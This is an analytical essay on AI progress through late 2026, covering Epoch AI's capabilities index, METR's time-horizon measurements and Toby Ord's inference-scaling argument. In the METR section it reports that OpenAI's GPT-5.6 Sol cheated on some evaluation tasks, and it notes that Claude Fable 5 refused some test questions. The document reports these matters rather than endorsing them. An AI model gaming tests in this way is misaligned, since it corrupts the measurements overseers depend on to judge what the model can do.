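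Training for a particular kind of task can also raise a score without a larger pretraining run. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder considered targeted data and reinforcement learning a plausible cause. Similar training could have raised Astra's scores. Preparation for one kind of puzzle probably does not explain all of Astra's progress, because it also had success on open mathematics problems, but reinforcement learning on mathematics could have produced that success.

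Astra is therefore good evidence that capabilities were still rising quickly in September 2026, but weak evidence about why. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a low pretraining loss, which is a more direct sign that pretraining had improved, but that loss was also reported without the compute used to reach it.

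## The Epoch Capabilities Index: whether the overall trend has steepened

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines easy old tests with hard new ones, so its single score can compare models too far apart in ability for any one test. From September 2024 to June 2026, the record score rose by about 14 points a year, more than twice as fast as before. The next two records, GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, were both above that trend, but including them raises the fitted rate only to about 16 points a year. How much faster AI itself has been improving is less certain, because the size of any change in pace depends on how the index spaces out its scores.

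### How Epoch AI estimates the scores

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so no single test can track progress for long. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Scores from models of intermediate ability show how much harder one test is than another. For example, o1-mini scored 47% on OTIS Mock AIME but 1% on FrontierMath.

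The index turns these connections into numbers with the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the ability of model m, which becomes its ECI score. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, meaning the ability at which the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope, α_b, is high if the benchmark's problems are all about equally hard and low if they vary widely in difficulty. σ is the S-shaped curve that made Astra's benchmark scores rise so suddenly. The table gives the predicted scores on two imaginary benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 140.

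| Model's ability | Score with a slope of 0.2 | Score with a slope of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 2% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 88% | 98% |
| 160 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so a computer program starts from guesses and uses them to predict every score. It then adjusts all three sets of numbers together until the predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible. An edition of the index from late 2025 used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks, so most models had scores on only some of them. Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model. It also keeps saturated tests such as GSM8K because they extend the series back to older models, according to a reply to readers of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

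The data don't fully determine the scale. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets two scores by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, which makes a point one twentieth of the estimated gap between those models. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model that scores 150 is not 15% better than one that scores 130.

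Under the index's formula, a gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success by e², or about 7.4, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2. This holds whether the model goes from 130 to 140 or from 150 to 160. The scale is linear in this sense, and Epoch AI says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When the index launched, for instance, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady gains on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

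Because the program fits all the scores together, a model's score can change without any new test of that model. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 161 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. By September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. The gaps between models can change more. OpenAI's o3 was nearly 6 points below GPT-5 in the late 2025 edition but only 3 points below it in September 2026. The earlier edition scored each reasoning setting of a model separately, which may explain part of the difference.

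### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI first reported an acceleration using data up to December 2025. It dated the change to April 2024 and found that the record had risen about 90% faster since then, at roughly 15 points a year. That implies a rate of about 8 points a year before the change. Epoch AI later divided the models by type instead of date, using data from 1 September 2026. The record among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models from March 2023 to February 2025.

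The ratio in the later analysis is larger, at more than two to one, probably in part because that analysis starts in 2023 with GPT-4, while the earlier work went further back. GPT-4 was an exceptional leap, scoring 126 when Meta's LLaMA-65B, released three weeks earlier, scored 110. A trend that starts from such a leap will look slow, because competitors spend the next year catching up.

The pace also changed within the slow period, which averaged 6 points a year. Between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the record rose by 1.4 points in nearly 13 months. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5, even though none of the models in this series were reasoning models. Progress had therefore begun to speed up before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The 1.4-point gain is uncertain, however, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's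 score runs from 121 to 130.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more thoroughly. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions of later scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months, which guards against choosing a complicated curve merely because it fits the past.

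Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One drew a straight line between successive records, so that a company could not make progress look faster by releasing models more often. Finally, Epoch AI dropped individual data points to see whether a different curve would then fit best. It describes this last step as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test, so the result has no significance level.

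The researchers applied the method to four measures of ability:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ECI | Faster since reasoning models |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Faster since reasoning models |
| An index combining several mathematics benchmarks | Faster since reasoning models |
| An index based on WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning programs | No acceleration |

For the first three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump, then progress two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so the evidence favours an acceleration over a single straight line but doesn't establish the exact form or size of that acceleration.

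WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

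### Whether the pace rose again in 2026

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI made a forecast by extending the line for reasoning models to the end of the year, using only data available two days before Astra's release. It calculated a 90% range for the next record score by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and allowing for the usual scatter of models around it. Astra scored 167 at first and 169 by November. Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. In the table, the forecast score for the date of Fable 5.2's release is interpolated between Epoch AI's weekly values.

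| Model | Release date | Forecast | 90% range | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 167, later 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 174 |

Astra scored well within its forecast range. Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above the central forecast, almost exactly at the top of its range. If the old trend still holds, only one result in twenty should reach the top of its range. With two new records, the chance that at least one would do so is closer to one in ten. Bogaart and colleagues describe Fable 5.2 as above the trend but call its score "just one data point". They mention that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but don't claim that this explains the result.

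Comparing records with GPT-5, whose score is 150 in every edition, seems to show a clearer acceleration:

| Interval | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, using its first score | 17 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, using its November score | 19 | 17.7 |
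| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 | 19.1 |

The pace was almost identical in the ten to eleven months before GPT-5 and the ten months after it. The higher rates at the bottom of the table depend on measuring on the day a new record appears. On 2 September 2026, the record was still Fable 5's 162.5, and the rate since GPT-5 was under 12 points a year. A day later, Astra had raised that rate to about 16. If no model beats Fable 5.2 before mid-April 2027, the rate will fall back to 14.

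A line fitted to all the records is less sensitive to this choice. Adding Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174 to Epoch AI's 13 earlier reasoning records raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.9 points a year, an increase of 12%. These scores come from two editions of the index, between which Epoch AI changed its statistical method and moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Subtracting a point from both new scores gives a slope of 15.6, an increase of 10%. Both increases are much smaller than the change in 2024 and far smaller than the sevenfold steepening in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

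Anthropic's 17-point rise on its own index between September and November could have been due to a change of scale, but the new records on the public index support a real jump. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that Astra, at 169, is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 therefore beat its predecessor's central score by more than 5 points in about ten weeks, when the old trend would have added fewer than 3. Because Fable 5.1 had been below the record, Anthropic could improve this much while the trend for the whole industry changed only slightly.

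Forecasters had expected something like this result. In April, traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put the chance of a top score from 170 to 175 at 28%, and from 175 to 180 at 26%. The full set of odds implies a median of about 174. Epoch AI's trend line reaches only 170 at the end of the year, so Fable 5.2's score was further from the trend line than from the traders' forecast.

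Epoch AI's November newsletter includes no scores for Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2. Bogaart and colleagues name Astra as the previous record holder, so no Gemini 4 model that Epoch AI had tested by then could have scored above 169. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a separate composite index from Artificial Analysis, moving ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This supports Fable 5.2's place at the top but doesn't independently show how fast models are improving. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 had already scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the firm then revised the index, so comparing the two scores directly would misleadingly suggest that Anthropic's best public model had barely improved.

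The Fable models are also hard to score for any index. Fable 5's safeguards made it refuse some test questions, and testers could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

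### Whether the index can measure acceleration at all

All of these rates assume that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. A model that beats another on nearly every test is probably more capable, but the scores don't show by how much. Counting each point below about 136 as 2.2 points, and leaving the rest unchanged, would keep every model's rank the same. But the record would then have risen by about 14 points a year both before and after reasoning models arrived, so the 2024 change in slope would disappear.

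The formula rules out this version of the scale only because Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched. Other curves could fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Replacing one shared curve with another would probably change small gaps more than the overall pattern. But if each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the data establish the order of the models and almost nothing about the distances between them.

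The choice of benchmarks is a further problem, because a gain in reasoning could appear in the index as a gain in general ability. Researchers design tests to separate the models of their time, and around 2024 they introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models arrived in the same period and were especially good at those tasks. A single score can't show whether a model has improved at everything or only at whatever the newest tests measure. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, which is consistent with the mix of tests having changed along with the models.

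This makes the agreement between Epoch AI's measures less convincing. The mathematics index shares FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME with the ECI. METR's time horizon combines very short tasks with longer ones that separate models more sharply, and the leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time the trend steepened. Two measures that changed in the same way at the same time could show the same false acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with a gentler slope, so it had no such transition. It showed no acceleration, but that result fits Epoch AI's explanation about reinforcement learning equally well.

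Even if the index's points were evenly spaced, it would still measure the ability to pass tests, which may not rise in step with usefulness. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi judged that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommended it for long, complex or difficult tasks. The same gain in points could therefore matter far more to a researcher than to someone writing emails.

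The best reply is that people can check this assumption about spacing. The formula predicts how each benchmark's score should rise with ability, and Epoch AI plots the actual results against these curves. If the common S-shape were badly wrong, the results would depart from the curves systematically. Where it fits well, an acceleration means that models' odds of success on these tests began to multiply faster. That is a real finding about the tests, though weaker evidence about intelligence in general. The redrawn scale that removes the acceleration also has to bend sharply at almost exactly the level where reasoning models appeared, and nothing in the formula suggests such a bend.

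This reply does not address the concern about which tests researchers chose to create, because the curves could fit well even if the benchmarks had come to favour reasoning. To settle that, researchers would need a varied set of tests, all written before 2024, that the 2026 models have not saturated. Few such tests can exist, because individual tests saturate, which is why researchers build an index.

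o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series passed it until GPT-4.5 did more than five months later. That lead would be the same on any scale that kept the models in order, whatever the spacing between scores. The claim that progress became 90% faster, by contrast, applies only to the ECI's own scale. The order of models can also be uncertain, and Bogaart and colleagues now express it as a probability. They give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5.

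Epoch AI's forecast is in points, so it can be checked against later scores however much capability a point represents. The straight line behind the forecast does depend on how the points are spaced, but it extends only a few months beyond the data, so a gentle bend in the scale would barely move it. The line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027 and 174 in mid-April. If several companies pass 174 well before April, that would be much stronger evidence of a faster trend than Fable 5.2's score alone. If none does, Fable 5.2 will have been about five months ahead of an unchanged trend.

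## METR's time horizons and its capability update of November 2026

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The horizon is expressed in units of time rather than arbitrary points like those of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but by spring 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks. According to press accounts, the update found that GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and that models still did worse than people at work that requires judgment.

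### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran each model on the same tasks and estimated how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that estimated chance is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

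The estimate comes from fitting an S-shaped logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon and σ is the same function as in Epoch AI's index. β sets how quickly success falls off with length. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original tasks. Those two points determine the curve, with β at about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third.

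| Time a person needs | Chance of success implied for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is very flat. A model with a horizon of almost five hours would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, and it would complete more than a fifth of week-long tasks if the curve still applied at that length.

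METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter post about the research, argues for using task length on the grounds that AI agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. But length can't be the only reason models fail. If a model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its actual 80% horizon is 27 minutes, which means that it fails some short tasks for reasons other than length.

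### Why the doubling time ranges from 89 days to seven months

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170 (METR, 2026). The first five rows below come from that release. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the values for the later models in those rows are somewhat too high. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May.

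| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
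| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fits a straight line. The estimate depends heavily on which release date the line starts from.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
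| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7× |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Horizons grew slowly at first and faster later, so a trend line fitted to the whole series averages the two periods. Starting in 2024 removes the slow years, but it leaves fewer models to fit and gives more weight to the newest, which have the widest confidence intervals. The choice of starting date strongly affects forecasts. From 16 hours, a year of growth at the long-run rate would raise the horizon to 58 hours, or about a week and a half of work, while a year at the fastest rate would raise it to 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

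Growth rates measured over still shorter periods are mostly noise. The implied doubling time is about six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, but two months or less from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in 37 months, or once every 4.5 months. That figure depends less on any one model, although calculating it requires using the lower bound for Mythos Preview as an exact value.

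Changing the tasks also made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. It had also switched to new testing software, but the horizons hardly differed when it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software.

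### How the best models outgrew the tasks

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to limit its horizon from above, so the upper end of its confidence interval was 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" and insisted that he wasn't exaggerating. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

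The 31 long tasks can barely separate the best models, as a rough calculation shows. It assumes that each task takes a person 12 hours and that success rates fall with task length as steeply as Mythos Preview's horizons imply (16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%). A model with a 16-hour horizon should then solve about 17 of the tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 22. Chance alone would typically move either result by about three tasks, so a doubled horizon is hard to distinguish from the effect of a lucky selection of tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set.

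Cheating by models has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures could make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes could make it too long, because the model might not have been able to.

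On the same illustrative curve, the three horizons correspond to about 15, 25 and 29 solved tasks out of 31, so four tasks account for the difference between 71 and 270 hours. Near the top of the set, how a few attempts are judged can change the horizon by more than a year of progress at the long-run rate. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

### The update of 20 November 2026

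METR responded with a broader set of tests, which it ran on publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Alongside the time horizon, the post introduces a capability index called the MCI. METR focused on abilities that matter for AI research and development because models that could do this work might speed up the creation of their successors.

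METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the headline results: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

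A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, multiplies the horizon by ten each year. It lies between METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days, so the update supports rapid exponential growth but gives no evidence of a sharp acceleration in 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 2.5-fold in the five months between Mythos Preview and Astra, which implies a similar doubling time of about 3.7 months. This agreement is weak evidence, because Mythos Preview's true horizon could have been anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours and METR measured the two models with different tasks.

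Epoch AI's index points to a similar rate. A trend fitted to the record scores through Fable 5.2 rises 15.9 points a year. If five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, as Naam assumes, the horizon doubles every 3.8 months. But both measures are weighted towards work that can be checked, so their agreement is little evidence of how fast models are improving at other work.

METR's judgment tasks address that gap. In one, a model had to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation could meet the bar without being useful, and the second may have been overstated in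 summary. Either way, models had improved at the task within a year but were still marginal at best.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these are expected if recent gains came mainly from reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked. A choice of research direction can't be checked in this way, and its outcome may take months to become clear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

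Trends are also much harder to measure on judgment tasks. METR's researchers can tell whether a model has come to meet a standard they set, but not how many times better it has become. Matt Putz, one of the post's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes progress only on work that can be scored, and nobody has a comparable rate for other work.

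### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the most sweeping criticism of the earlier charts, argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between its tasks and ordinary work. A computer scores every task, so none can depend much on open-ended judgment. Models don't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, and few tasks require efficient use of a limited resource or severely penalize a single mistake.

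METR conceded the main point when it introduced the measure in 2025. It wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, and that the link between rising horizons and real-world effects was unclear. METR defends the measure as a way to track progress within a defined kind of work. The open-ended tasks in the November update are a more practical reply, and the results so far support Witkin's suspicion that performance on tidy tasks overstates performance elsewhere.

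Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group, drawn from METR's own professional circle. A small sample makes the level of the horizon uncertain, but it doesn't necessarily distort the trend. If the people timed took twice as long as a typical expert on every task, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would be unchanged. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend, and that possibility is harder to dismiss because METR mostly timed people on the short tasks and estimated the times for the long ones. METR acknowledged the shortage of measured times when it released Time Horizon 1.1.

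A third complaint is that the 50% success bar is too low, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and Witkin agrees that they have improved at a similar rate. The choice of bar therefore affects estimates of what models can do today far more than estimates of how fast they are improving, at least on METR's tasks.

OpenAI's data on its own research suggest that this is less true of real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help.

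| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, which he puts at about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Forecasters had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, who are slower than someone who already knows the code. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects how messy real assignments are.

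Naam's finding that real-world progress has been slow depends partly on the success rate required. Drawing a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two categories, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. The October curve is flatter than the March one, which means the agents improved most on the longer tasks and still failed on many short ones.

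Two points are too few to determine a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of OpenAI's data. The researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. But a model can plausibly take on much longer tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. The kind of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

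For long-range forecasts, an error in the length of time horizons matters less than an error in how fast they double. If real horizons are a tenth of METR's estimates but double just as quickly, they stay about 12 months behind. If they double every five months instead of every 3.6, the lag keeps growing.

### What forecasters expected

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, asked what the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes (Naam gives it as 4 hours), about 20 minutes short of the forecast with nearly eight months of the year left.

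If the experts had extrapolated from Mythos Preview, their answer would have implied a near halt in progress. From that starting point, the best 80% horizon would reach about 7 hours by the end of December even if it doubled only every seven months, and about 14 hours if it doubled every four. More likely, they started from the shorter horizons measured before Mythos Preview or expected the trend to slow.

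Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of METR's analysis of pretraining loss, made a similar mistake. She published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and then joined METR. By February, her expectations for software engineering already felt "much too conservative", as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Cotra knew the subject unusually well, so ignorance of METR's data doesn't explain the miss. She revised her forecast when the measurements were at their noisiest, but the November update supports the revision more firmly than the Opus 4.6 result could.

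Other forecasts were too high. According to Naam, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described a fast takeoff in which models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Astra's horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, is well short of that, even though METR's tasks favour models and the measure requires only a 50% success rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 160 hours, or roughly a working month, by April 2027.

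## Longer reasoning: how much of the gain is paid for at each use

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and o3, although the loss of their base models barely changed. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting the models reason for longer before answering. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the gain came from longer reasoning and that further reinforcement learning would bring poor returns. His figures for an early reasoning model are plausible, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen quickly since then, and overall progress had not slowed by November 2026.

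### Why scores can rise while pretraining loss stays the same

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so later training cannot change it. For example, a base model might solve a problem on one attempt in ten. If reinforcement learning then trains it to usually take the approach that worked, its score rises sharply, even though it has become no better at predicting ordinary text.

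A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, about two operations per parameter, and a problem with many steps may need more than that. Longer reasoning helps because it adds computation and lets the model use the intermediate results it has written out when it produces later tokens. The model can also check its work or try another approach.

The compute used to answer questions adds up quickly. Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, and a model of that size needs about 1.4 × 10^14 to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. At that length, 4.2 billion answers would use as much compute as the training did. At 30,000 tokens per answer, 140 million would. A service that handles 100 million questions a day would reach that total in six weeks with the short answers and in a day and a half with the long ones.

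### Ord's estimate for one pair of models

Ord set out his method in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). The method requires a reasoning model and the model it was built from. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the previous Sonnet, released in October 2024. With data from Epoch AI, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it produced at different reasoning budgets. The scores lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of tokens added about the same number of points.

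Ord then compared the older model's score with the height of this line at the same answer length. He attributed the difference between the two to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
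| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's and cost about 30 times as much per use. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training and longer reasoning each contributed about half of the gain. They had compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its reasoning was turned off. Ord points out that Claude still wrote about twice as much as the older model in that mode, so some of the gain Ho and Berg credited to training came from longer output.

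These figures cover one pair of models from one company on three tests with checkable answers. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, the gain at equal length would include that improvement, so reinforcement learning would have contributed even less. The straight line is a weakness, especially on OTIS Mock AIME, because scores cannot rise above 100%. Ord expected that with an S-shaped curve, longer reasoning would still account for much more of the gain than reinforcement learning.

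Ord's split is more informative about who pays for the gain than about what caused it. The 28 points on MATH that Ord assigns to longer answers also required reinforcement learning, because without it the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord assigns them to length because longer answers cost money at each use.

### Whether reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord's broader claim about reinforcement learning rests mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Roughly a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a similar increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises Ord's argument and replies to it.

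A hundredfold increase in inference compute multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 16. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplied them by about 4, so matching the gain from inference would take two such increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

The table applies these rates to an example model whose developer starts by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

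| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Odds of success | Increase in reasoning length with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.01 | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 1.1 | 2× | about 3× |
| 100× | 2 | 4× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 11 | 8× | about 32× |
| 10,000× | 101 | 16× | 100× |

The first hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles the total training compute. The next one brings the same improvement in odds but multiplies the total by about 50. On these figures, companies could get large gains from reinforcement learning while it was a small part of training, but later gains would require far more compute.

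Epoch AI agreed that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. It was much less confident in the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was so cheap. Ord found roughly consistent results when he compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5, but these are also all OpenAI models.

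The gain from additional reinforcement learning also depends on the method. Epoch AI cites experiments in which an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method, on comparable tests. If the slope on OpenAI's chart doubled, a hundredfold increase in training compute would achieve what Ord expected to take a 10,000-fold increase. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they do not establish the slope for today's largest models, but they do show that a curve from 2024 is a poor basis for setting a limit on later training.

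Outsiders cannot easily update the estimate with newer models, because each release combines more reinforcement learning with other changes. A clean test would apply different amounts of reinforcement learning to the same base model, which only the companies can do at this scale.

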